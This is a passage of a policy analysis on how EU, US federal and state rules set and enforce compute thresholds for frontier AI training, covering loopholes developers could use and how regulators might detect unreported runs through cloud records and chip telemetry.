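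Reuse covers distillation and two related methods. In kickstarting, a trained model gives demonstrations to a student model that may end up better than its teacher. In reincarnation, developers use previously trained systems to speed up the reinforcement learning of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude from published experiments that such methods can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. One kickstarting experiment needed 9.6 times fewer steps, but in another comparison the best distilled language models used 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of these experiments were not designed to measure savings.

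One proposed remedy is a law that covers every student model whose teacher model exceeded the threshold. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for models made by reuse, to 10^24 FLOP in Europe. Because so many developers now train on other models' outputs, the second remedy would come close to lowering the threshold for everyone. The first is better aimed at a developer that trains a very large teacher, never releases it and sells only the student, but it would also cover many small students that pose little risk. Requiring a notice for the teacher itself would be simpler, because the regulator would learn of the most capable model directly.

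Model expansion means using a trained model's parameters as part of a larger new model, which then learns faster than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute saving at between 20 and 76 per cent. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train the smaller model, but this adds back little of what expansion saves. In one experiment, expansion roughly halved the compute needed, and training the small model took only 1 per cent of the total. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained conventionally with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP while using, and accurately reporting, about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

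They would lower the European threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 if the law assumes the largest saving. Singling out one method seems unwise. Developers constantly find ways to train equally good models with less compute, and most do so to save money. A separate threshold for each method would soon be out of date and would give companies a new reason to argue about what their method is called.

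Regularly reviewing the general threshold would deal with such savings more evenly, though a review could raise or lower it. Better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, but Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP because the present one covers too many older models for the regulator to examine. They also recommend reviewing it twice a year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

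The last method moves computing from training to use. A model can generate many answers to a question and choose the best, or work through a problem for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. Larger increases can replace even more for mathematics and programming. They propose adding the equivalent amount of training compute to the model's total. Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the usual compute per request would count as one trained with about 10^26 FLOP.

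This remedy would be hard to apply before release, when a developer may not know how much computing its customers will buy. Two customers could also use the same model at very different settings. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the method makes every request more expensive, so few companies would choose it just to avoid a notice. A company might still choose it for a small number of valuable tasks. It could state in its notice the highest setting at which it plans to run the model.

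### When another company modifies a model

The European Commission treats all later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If an unrelated company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission set this threshold high so that most developers could build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's online service and never holds the parameters, the Commission's guidelines suggest that who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the parameters.

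Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and three unrelated companies modify it one after another, each using 0.9 × 10^25:

| Stage | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of the model it started from | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 × 10^25 | – | 3 × 10^25 |
| First modification | 0.9 × 10^25 | 30% | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Second modification | 0.9 × 10^25 | 23% | 4.8 × 10^25 |
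| Third modification | 0.9 × 10^25 | 19% | 5.7 × 10^25 |

A third of the original model's training compute is 10^25 FLOP, and no single modification exceeds it. Together the modifications add 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 90 per cent of the original and nearly three times the amount that would require notice for a new model. The guidelines contain no rule for adding successive modifications together. Read in their ordinary sense, they make none of the three companies a provider, and the Commission receives no notice after the one for the original model. If each company measures its share against the version it started from, the amount it can add without becoming a provider grows with each step.

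The case is more doubtful if the same company makes all three modifications. The guidelines do not define where one modification ends and the next begins, so the company could present them as separate projects. But the one-third figure is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission could reasonably apply it to all three together. By the formula Pistillo and Villalobos use, 90 per cent more compute would lower the loss by about 9 per cent, more than four times the change they treat as reliable. This assumes the extra training is as effective as training from scratch.

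Each step in the example would have counted under an earlier draft. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) set a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for modifying a model with systemic risk. The Commission replaced it with a share of the original model's compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it wanted to treat models of different sizes equally. The fixed limit still applies to a company that neither knows the original model's compute nor can estimate it. In the example, such a company would become a provider, while a company that knew or could estimate the figure would not become one by doing the same work.

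The draft also covered a model that passed the threshold only because of a modification. Suppose the original used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The addition is only 31 per cent of the original's compute. Under the draft, the second company would have had to notify the Commission if it knew, or could reasonably have known, the original's compute. Under the final guidelines, the second company isn't a provider, and the original developer has done nothing that requires a notice. A court might not accept that nobody is responsible for reporting a model above the statutory threshold, but drafters shouldn't rely on a court to close the gap.

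A better rule would count all training compute used since the last notified version, whoever did the training, and require a new notice once it exceeds a third of the notified version's training compute or a fixed limit, whichever is lower. With the draft's limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, each of the three companies in the example would have to file. For a model with no notified version, the ordinary threshold should apply to all of its training compute.

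### "Narrow", experimental and internal models

A developer may also accept the total but argue that the law does not cover this kind of model. The AI Act's notification duty applies only to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines still exclude a model that meets these conditions if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as turning speech into text. Models that predict the weather or play chess don't meet the conditions.

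Classification depends on what the model can do, so a company can't get a general chatbot classified as a narrow model by advertising it as a legal assistant. Programming models are harder to classify. The draft guidelines listed a model trained only on code as an example of a narrow model. The final guidelines drop this example and state that "text" includes code, so a large programming model meets the conditions. They don't specify whether skill at many kinds of programming counts as a wide range of tasks. This matters because a strong programming model may also be good at finding security flaws.

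The procedure favours a provider that calls its model narrow. A provider that accepts its model is general-purpose but thinks it poses no systemic risk must notify the Commission and prove the absence of that risk. A provider that considers its model narrow files nothing, so nobody reviews that judgment unless the Commission happens to hear of the model.

Research models raise a similar problem. The Act excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission's draft quotes a recital, an explanatory passage of the Act, under which this must be their "sole purpose", and the duties apply if the developer later markets the model. But a laboratory may begin a run in good faith as an experiment, then decide to sell the result because it turned out well. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate their compute before a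 large run starts, but the guidelines include no test for when an experiment has become a future product.

A company can also keep a model for its own use. The same recital exempts a model used only for internal processes if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". One could read this as removing the exemption for these models. But the recital ties the start of the obligations to a developer placing a model on the market, and a recital can't create a duty that isn't in the Act's articles.

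The unreleased teacher in the first example falls into this gap. If the company uses it to generate data for a commercial model, the teacher is arguably essential to providing a product, so the company should give notice of it. The company could answer that the teacher was only a development tool that customers never use. The guidelines' broad wording on internal use supports the first reading, but their exclusion of research and development supports the second, and they don't address the case directly. California's definition avoids this argument because it does not depend on release, although the state doesn't require notice of the run.

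A drafter could largely avoid these disputes by requiring notice of every run above the threshold, whatever its purpose. The developer could state in the notice that the model is narrow, experimental or internal, and the regulator could then waive the heavier duties. A weather service with a very large model would have to fill in a short form, and a developer would have to justify its label while the regulator could still check it.

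## When should notice be due, and how can timing defeat it?

A law that covers every large run, whatever its label, must still set a deadline for notice. If the deadline is late, a developer can comply fully without the regulator learning of the model in time to influence it. If the deadline depends on an event the developer controls, such as a decision or a release, the developer can delay notice by postponing that event.

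### Five possible moments

| Notice due | What the regulator can still influence | How a developer could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer reserves compute | Security of the site, plans for testing, timing of the run | Reserve capacity without naming a purpose, or use chips it already owns |
| When training starts | Security of the parameters, plans for testing, later stages of training | Treat the early weeks as an experiment |
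| When the total crosses the threshold | Remaining training, testing, internal use | Pause just below the threshold, or train slowly |
| Before internal use | Who gets access, and with what safeguards | Describe early use as testing |
| Before public release | Safeguards for users, and whether to publish the parameters | Keep the model in-house, or offer it to customers as a trial |

The earliest of these moments is also the vaguest. A company that rents chips signs a dated contract, but it may not yet know what it will train. A company that owns its chips only allocates them internally, and it can change that allocation at any time. The start of training is easier to identify, because a developer can't postpone it without postponing the model. The developer could still call the first weeks an experiment, but a count of training compute across the model's whole lineage would include those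 weeks if the final model was built on them.

Making notice due only after a run's total compute crosses the threshold can leave the regulator almost no time before training ends. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady pace over 100 days. The run crosses the European threshold of 10^25 on day 83. If the developer then has two weeks to give notice, the regulator may not hear of the run until day 97, three days before it ends.

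### The European two-week clock

The AI Act avoids this result by starting the two weeks when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first. In the example, the developer knew from its own plan that the run would cross the threshold, so the notice was due around the start of training.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider may have to notify before training is complete, even if it can't be certain how the run will end. The standard is whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. The guidelines also tell providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts, because developers plan such runs and allocate the chips in advance. A provider that skipped the estimate therefore can't easily plead ignorance.

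The guidelines don't say how long before the run the provider must make its estimate, so a provider that makes it the day before could file on day 13. That does little harm in a 100-day run. The contents of the notice are a bigger weakness. The guidelines ask in particular for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method behind the estimate, but they don't mention a start date or an expected end date. Without those dates, the Commission can't tell from the notice how much time it has. A drafter could fix both problems by requiring the dates and making the notice due two weeks after the decision to train, and in any case before training starts.

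### The Commerce Department's quarterly reports

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed fixed reporting dates instead. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), companies would have had to report on the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. A run planned for September would have appeared in both the April and July notices, so the department would have seen any change of plan between them.

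The company would have given notice by email. The department would then have sent questions about the training, its security, the ownership of the parameters and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that had reported a run and had nothing new to report would have had to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row. These confirmations are useful because a company that wanted to hide its next run would have had to lie in writing, whereas under most notification rules it need only stay silent.

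Companies would also have had to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the usual 16-bit precision. This would have helped with short runs, but not enough. If training reaches 40 per cent of a cluster's peak speed, about 32,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in the 91 days between 15 April and 15 July. That is only about a third of the number of chips that would have triggered a report. A company that decided on such a run on 16 April could have finished it before the next notice was due.

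Few companies can plan a run of that size overnight, so the gap would mainly have helped a company willing to claim falsely that it had. Requiring companies to report new decisions made between quarterly dates within two weeks would have closed the gap.

The proposal never took effect. It implemented Executive Order 14110, which was revoked about three months after the public comment deadline. By then the department had used the order only to send a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The draft also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports from companies for national defence. That statute did not depend on the order, so a later president could probably revive the reports without a new law from Congress.

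### Notice at release in California and New York

The two state laws set much later deadlines. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a developer can comply by releasing the report and the model at the same time. The report covers details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments.

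The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats this deadline word for word. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the governor made her approval of the original bill conditional on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but exclude access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The exclusion makes sense because outside testers need access before anyone can report their findings. But a developer could let dozens of business customers use a model for months and call it an evaluation. Limiting the length of such trials or the number of users would make that harder.

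For internal use, which neither law counts as deployment, each state relies on the risk summaries that large developers normally send every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, while in New York the responsible office has to agree to the change. New York's rule is better, because a California developer that chose a yearly schedule would have to justify it only if the state objected.

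Neither law sets a date for the first assessment of a new model. A developer's published framework must explain how the developer reviews risks when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company, but the developer largely decides what counts as extensive. A model could therefore be in daily use for months before either state received anything about it.

### Runs that grow, never end or stay in-house

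Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, sees after two months that the model is still improving quickly, and extends the run to 1.3 × 10^25. The European guidelines handle this case fairly well. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute. The two-week notification period starts when it learns that the total will cross the threshold, in this case on the day it decides to extend. A lineage total stops the developer from presenting the extension as a new run. But the duty should depend on the number of operations rather than dates, because a developer may extend its schedule only to reach the total it had planned, as the organisers of Covenant-72B did.

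It is harder to deal with a developer that always meant to go further and later calls the increase unplanned. The developer's reservations offer a check. If a company estimates 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP but has set aside 6,000 H100s for 100 days, it has room for about twice that amount:

6,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 40% × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Developers may reserve spare capacity in good faith, because runs fail and chips break. But a rule could require a developer to explain why it reserved more capacity than it planned to use, or to give notice whenever its reserved capacity would take the run past the threshold. The law could treat an unplanned increase like a snap military exercise, excusing the developer from reporting before the run but still requiring it to report the increase within days and keep the records of its decision.

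Some training never formally ends, because a developer may keep improving the same model for years and release a new version every few months. The European Commission counts all of this work as one model's lifecycle, so a single notice may have to cover the model's whole life. If a provider reports a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it further until the total is ten times as large, the Commission's guidelines don't require another notice, though the provider must keep assessing the risks and updating its documentation. A provider must notify again only if it had persuaded the Commission that its model posed no systemic risk and the facts behind that decision change substantially or prove to have been wrong.

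A duty to update the notice would deal with this. If the provider had to report each time total compute had grown by a third, tenfold growth would produce eight further notices. A fixed step of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would produce 33. A small fixed step may suit modifications by unrelated companies, but for one developer's continuous training, a proportional step gives the regulator nearly as much information with far fewer notices.

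None of these totals covers long internal use before release, because running a finished model isn't training, so internal use needs its own deadline. Notice could be due before anyone outside the team that built the model starts using it, or 30 days after the training total crosses the threshold, whichever comes first. The 30-day limit matters because a developer can describe almost any internal use as testing. If the model keeps learning from its work inside the company, that learning is training and belongs in the total.

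### How long a run can sensibly last

Some rules use a rolling total, which counts only the training compute used within a recent window, such as the past 12 months. If the window is too short, a developer can stay below the threshold by training slowly. With a six-month window and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a steady 18-month run could use almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP without any six-month total reaching the threshold.

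The right length depends on how long a developer would want to train. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline. If it starts later, it can buy better chips, use better methods and spend more money, but it has less time to train. If these advantages together grow at a rate g per year, a run of L years before the deadline yields an amount proportional to

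L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Beyond that length, a rival that starts later will overtake the run. Splitting g into its parts gives the longest sensible run, T:

T = 1 / (gH + gS + gI)

Here gH is the growth of computing power per dollar, gS the growth of software efficiency and gI the growth of spending. All three are logarithmic rates, so chips that improve 1.37-fold a year give gH = ln 1.37 ≈ 0.315. Rahman works out two cases, one for current growth and one for a world in which a treaty holds AI development back:

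| | Hardware | Software | Spending | Sum of rates | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth per year | 1.37× (0.315) | 3× (1.099) | 3.5× (1.253) | 2.666 | 0.375 years, or 4.5 months |
| Growth under a strict treaty | 6% (0.058) | 50% (0.405) | 3% (0.030) | 0.493 | 2.03 years, or 740 days |

Ordinary percentages give the wrong answer in the formula. For current growth, entering 0.37 + 2 + 2.5 would give only two and a half months.

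The 4.5-month figure is probably too short to use as a limit. It is based on a developer buying all its chips at the start, which gives it a reason to wait for a bigger budget. Epoch AI believes developers can add new chips during a run, with some engineering effort, and leaves spending out of its main estimate, which is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a similar case to their article, using older growth rates, and got 10.2 months.

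Real runs have also been getting longer, with Epoch AI finding that training time for leading language models has grown about 40% a year since 2020 and expecting it to reach the limit around 2027. Companies that rent a small share of a cloud provider's chips have the opposite incentive. They can wait until close to the deadline and then train briefly on a large number of chips, which is another reason not to rely on quarterly dates alone.

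### How long the window must be

A window should at least be longer than the longest sensible run. That would be more than 14 months if Epoch AI's upper figure is right, and more than two years under a strict treaty.

The same reasoning also shows when slow training stops being worthwhile. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can do only so many operations per window, however good its chips or large its budget. Waiting helps it only through better software, so gH and gI drop out of the formula:

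T = 1 / gS = 1 / ln 3 ≈ 0.91 years, or 11 months

If the window is at least this long, a developer that stretches its run beyond the window ends up with a worse model than if it had waited and trained within one window using newer methods. This assumes that the developer keeps the methods it started with, which isn't always true. The growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that software progress is between twofold and sixfold a year, and at twofold the minimum window rises to 17 months.

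A window of 18 months therefore looks reasonable at present. Under the treaty in Rahman's second case, software would improve by only 50 per cent a year, and 1/ln 1.5 is about two and a half years. A three-year window would be safer in that case, particularly because a developer that is breaking a treaty may care less about getting the best model for its money.

Longer windows have a drawback when the law counts a whole corporate group's training, because they bring in more unrelated work. No window is necessary for a single model, since the lineage total can run from the first operation and never expire.

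### Trade secrets and false alarms

Developers can reasonably object that early notice reveals their plans. A competitor who learned the size and start date of a run could estimate how large the next model will be and when to expect it. The Commerce Department described the information it wanted as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it.

The law can prevent much disclosure. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. California and New York exempt summaries of internal-use assessments from their public records laws and limit who in the responsible office may read them. These protections don't stop hackers or an official who later joins a competitor.

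Regulators would do better to ask for little at first. A notice could give the compute as a range, along with the dates and a contact person. The European guidelines already work partly this way, advising providers to describe the model's architecture, data and training techniques only if they want to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commerce Department's plan to ask every company for its security measures in writing was less prudent, because a central file of those answers would be an obvious target for spies. Officials could read about the measures at each company's offices instead.

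Early notice will also produce false alarms, because developers cancel, delay and shrink their runs. Most would do little harm. In Europe the heavier duties begin only once a model meets the threshold, so a provider that reports a run and then cancels it has lost only the time spent on the notice. The Commerce Department estimated that reporting to it would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies reported.

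A developer could do more harm by reporting every run it might carry out, because the regulator could no longer tell from its notices what it is doing. Each notice should therefore name a planned start date, and the developer should have to confirm the start or withdraw the notice on that date. The Commerce Department thought in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. Even if the number is now several times larger, it is small enough that a regulator with doubts about a notice could call the developer.

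## Can a regulator find a large training run that nobody reported?

If a developer never files a notice, the regulator has nothing to check. The European Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified, but it has to learn of the model first. Learning of a model is easy once it is on public sale, though the Commission must still estimate its training compute. A model that the developer keeps in-house is much harder to find.

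A regulator has the best chance of finding an unreported run when the developer rents its chips, because another company then holds records of the work and has less reason to lie about it. The run might also take place in a data centre that the authorities already know about, where they would have to work out what the chips are doing, or on chips whose location nobody has recorded.

### What a cloud provider knows

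Cloud providers charge by the chip and the hour, so they have to measure how much each customer uses. Heim and colleagues went through the information that providers hold and asked how easily a customer could falsify it:

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and payment details | Yes | Often |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes | Hardly ever |
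| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| Activity of individual chips | Some do | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| Code, training data and model | No | Not applicable |

Rental records alone can rule out a large run. A customer that rents 500 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days can perform at most about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, even if the chips run nonstop in fast 8-bit arithmetic. That is below the European threshold of 10^25, so the provider can rule out a run of that size on those chips without looking at the customer's code. If the maximum is above the threshold, the records show only that a large run was possible. The customer might have trained several small models or used the chips to run a model that answers questions from the public.

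The provider also has to know who the customer is. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim propose checks modelled on those used by banks. A company that wanted a very large amount of computing power would have to prove its incorporation, name its directors and owners, and describe its purpose in general terms. The provider would then watch for use that didn't fit the description, such as a pattern typical of training when the customer had said it was only running a finished model.

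Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this problem by telling the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. American developers were to report their own training runs, and Heim and colleagues point out that the order gave no way to check those reports. The AI Act and the three state laws also rely on developers to make the required notifications and disclosures, so they don't provide a way to check them either.

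The newest American rules on cloud computing serve a different purpose. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An earlier rule, published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

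To comply, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and an AI regulator would need the same information to add up the work of related companies. But neither rule makes anyone report a training run. The licence requirement may also reduce what the American government can see. Before it took effect, the Carnegie Endowment observed that leaving cloud access unregulated let the government see what Chinese technology companies were doing. The government would lose that visibility if these companies moved to Chinese-owned data centres.

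A broader American scheme would face two legal obstacles. The first is antitrust law. Providers would have to compare records to spot a customer that had divided its work among them, and Egan and Heim warn that the law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Having each provider report separately to the regulator would probably avoid the problem. The second is the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that courts may treat a provider as an agent of the government if it has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers. It also argues that customers may have weaker privacy protection for usage figures than for encrypted content. Both points favour a scheme based on rental records, which providers already keep for billing.

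### Adding up one customer's work

Seferis and Fist turn these records into a procedure for detecting compute structuring:

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the work is for. Anything that the customer declares as training counts as training.
2. For all other work, the provider compares three figures with set limits: the total number of operations, the operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. Work above all three limits counts as training, and work above only one or two counts as possible training. The provider can ignore the rest.
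3. The provider or a central authority collects all the training and possible training by the same customer and adds together the jobs that ran one after another.
4. It also adds together jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. If any of these sums exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to reach the threshold within about three years, an inspector takes a closer look.

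The limit on total operations in step 2 must be well below the legal threshold, or the pieces of a divided run would be excluded before anyone added them up. For a threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24. The same ratio would give 10^23 for the European threshold.

In the earlier example, a company trains one model in four stages of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If each stage lasts 30 days, the running total passes the European threshold only in the third month. The speed test gives a result much sooner, because from the first day the company is performing about 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second, nearly fifteen times the speed at which it would reach 10^25 in three years. Dividing the run doesn't change this speed, and disguising the run doesn't lower it, because a customer can add pointless activity but can't remove the operations that the training needs.

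The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Seferis and Fist did not test the procedure on real cloud customers' records. They argue that it would work if fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs and developers want to finish training within about 18 months. The providers would also have to record the necessary figures, verify their customers' identities, and share information about large jobs with one another or with a central authority. They acknowledge that this sharing is only partial at present, and they expect the main difficulty to be political, since the United States, the EU and China would all have to take part.

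### How many customers the speed test would flag

Three years is about 95 million seconds. For the American threshold, the speed limit is therefore

10^26 FLOP ÷ 95 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second

If training reaches 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, the limit corresponds to

1.06 × 10^18 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 40%) ≈ 2,700 chips

Few customers rent 2,700 H100s for work that could be training. But the European threshold is ten times lower, so the limit there would be 270 chips, or 34 eight-chip servers. A start-up with a moderately popular chatbot might need that many just to answer its users, and the test would flag the start-up even if it never trained anything.

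Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they consider a missed run worse than an unnecessary inspection, and because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. This is reasonable if only those models reach the threshold, but less convincing if a mid-sized company can cross it. Banks give some idea of the possible cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

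A low threshold also weakens the assumption that there are few providers to monitor. Perhaps fewer than ten can host a run on tens of thousands of chips, but a great many can rent out 270. A regulator could see that a developer had divided its work among small providers only if all of them reported. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, recommend monitoring cloud use below a threshold for signs of splitting, and a regulator would have to extend this monitoring to small providers.

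The procedure also depends on identifying the customer correctly. It adds up jobs by customer, so four sister companies count separately unless somebody has recorded their common owner. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers protect privacy by reporting code numbers instead of names. That could work, but every provider would have to use the same number for the same corporate group, and someone would have to keep the list of groups up to date.

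The three-year limit also reflects a different goal. Seferis and Fist regard a developer that needs three years or more as "effectively safe", since the rest of the industry will have moved ahead by then. A notification duty is stricter. The law still requires a developer to report a model that passes 10^25 FLOP after four years of slow training, and only the running total would reveal it.

### Parallel work that exchanges little data

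For jobs that run side by side, the procedure relies on the data passing between them. Seferis and Fist considered methods that cut this traffic 500-fold and thought that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a visible amount at the largest scale. Ordinary training in one data centre shouldn't need to exchange data with the outside world, whereas copies of a model in different places have to exchange updates at regular intervals, in a recognisable pattern. They concede only that the procedure would fail if training needed almost no exchange, for instance if developers could train the parts of a model independently and join them at the end.

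Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, suggests that training traffic is harder to detect than previously thought. A full update for its 72 billion parameters is 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but after compression each participant had to send less than 1.5 gigabytes, and only once every 30 steps. Transfers of that size would hardly stand out among the datasets and video that customers copy every day. Their regular timing might still make them detectable, though backup programs also run on a schedule. To link jobs to the same training run, a regulator should also ask who pays for them rather than rely on traffic alone.

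### Telling training apart from other work

The speed test would be far more useful if a provider could exclude customers that are only running finished models (inference). Earlier researchers had some success with this. Heim and colleagues describe a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a supercomputer at MIT, on which programs distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted the result would carry over to commercial data centres, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves in a standardised way. They also thought a 5 per cent error rate might be too high when each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to the authorities.

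Nobody in those tests was trying to hide anything. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, examined what happens when someone tries to hide training. They recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips already produce every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these gives access to the customer's code or data. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They deliberately disguised 421 of the training runs. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts the runs into training and everything else.

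The classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate overall. It detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. To test it against unfamiliar disguises, Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly left one family of disguises out of its training data and tested it on that family. Its accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent, excluding disguises by an evader who had studied the classifier's inner workings. Against that kind of evader, detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent, so a regulator would have to keep the classifier secret and update it often.

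These figures look better than they would in practice, because 62 per cent of the test runs were training. A regulator searching for hidden runs would face the opposite mix. Suppose that customers have described 10,000 jobs as something other than training, and that ten of them are hidden training:

10 × 98.9% ≈ 10 correct alarms

9,990 × 3.06% ≈ 306 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 32 would be correct. Repeating the measurement might not help much, because a job that resembles training today will probably resemble it tomorrow. Applying the size and speed tests first would help much more. If they leave 100 jobs, including all ten hidden runs, the classifier would produce about three false alarms and ten correct ones. An inspector could investigate those 13 cases far more thoroughly than the 316 alarms produced without the tests.

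The experiments were also small. Rahman and Tajdari's runs used at most eight chips at a time and lasted less than three minutes on average, whereas a large run uses thousands of chips. Larger runs may be easier to detect. The classifier recognised at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on several chips, partly because chips that train together have to communicate in characteristic ways. But large-scale inference also links many chips, and nobody can tell from these experiments how often the classifier would mistake it for training in a data centre with 50,000 chips.

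Rahman and Tajdari expect energy use to remain a reliable clue that a chip is training, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. But the monitor doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed, and a chip that trains on one million tokens could use about as much energy as one that runs inference on three million. A power reading may not always be enough to identify training, so the classifier also needs patterns over time.

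A harder problem is that developers now build models partly with inference. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning can be inference, and Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning among their categories of ordinary training. Generating synthetic data is entirely inference, yet the computing used to generate private synthetic data counts towards the European total. Even a perfect classifier would classify this work as inference, so the regulator's total would be too low. The classifier is best at finding large pre-training runs, and a regulator would have to ask the developer about the rest.

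### When the developer owns the chips

A regulator can trust rental records and chip readings only if it can trust whoever supplies them. A cloud customer controls its own programs but not the provider's machines, so it can't easily change what the provider measures. A developer that owns the data centre controls everything, including the readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that such a developer has chips with three safeguards: protected readings, a digital signature that prevents anyone from substituting another chip's readings, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Their accuracy figures don't apply to a developer that can send false numbers.

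Some chips already have part of this technology. The H100 has a protected area where a program can run without the machine's owner reading or altering it, and Heim and colleagues hope customers could use such areas to prove facts about their work without revealing anything else. But the methods still needed testing when they wrote in 2024. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate of two to four years for building them into AI chips and servers, and older chips would stay in use for years after that.

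A government may also be less willing to provide better proof because of what it could reveal. An essay in War on the Rocks considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, and argues that every additional assurance may expose valuable information. It says of the problems in verifying AI agreements that "an improvement in one can worsen another". Detailed chip readings, for example, might reveal how efficiently a rival trains its models. A domestic regulator has less of this problem because it can keep the readings secret and punish officials who leak them.

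Ownership also explains why researchers reach such different conclusions about detection. Seferis and Fist find it "likely feasible" when a developer rents from a few large providers that all cooperate. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) finds that a proposed treaty, which would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, does not sufficiently address developers that spread a run over distributed hardware. Both can be right, because independent companies hold records of every chip in the first case, while in the second the developer can own many small clusters that no one has registered, though training on them would be much less efficient.

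Neither of these cases fits the largest developers well. Google trains in its own data centres, and others work with cloud companies that have invested in them. The authorities know where these data centres are, but the developer or a close partner holds the records. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal computing, so that a company couldn't avoid them by claiming it isn't a customer, and they recommend extra outside scrutiny. Some of that scrutiny has to rely on evidence that the developer doesn't produce.

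### Evidence from outside the data centre

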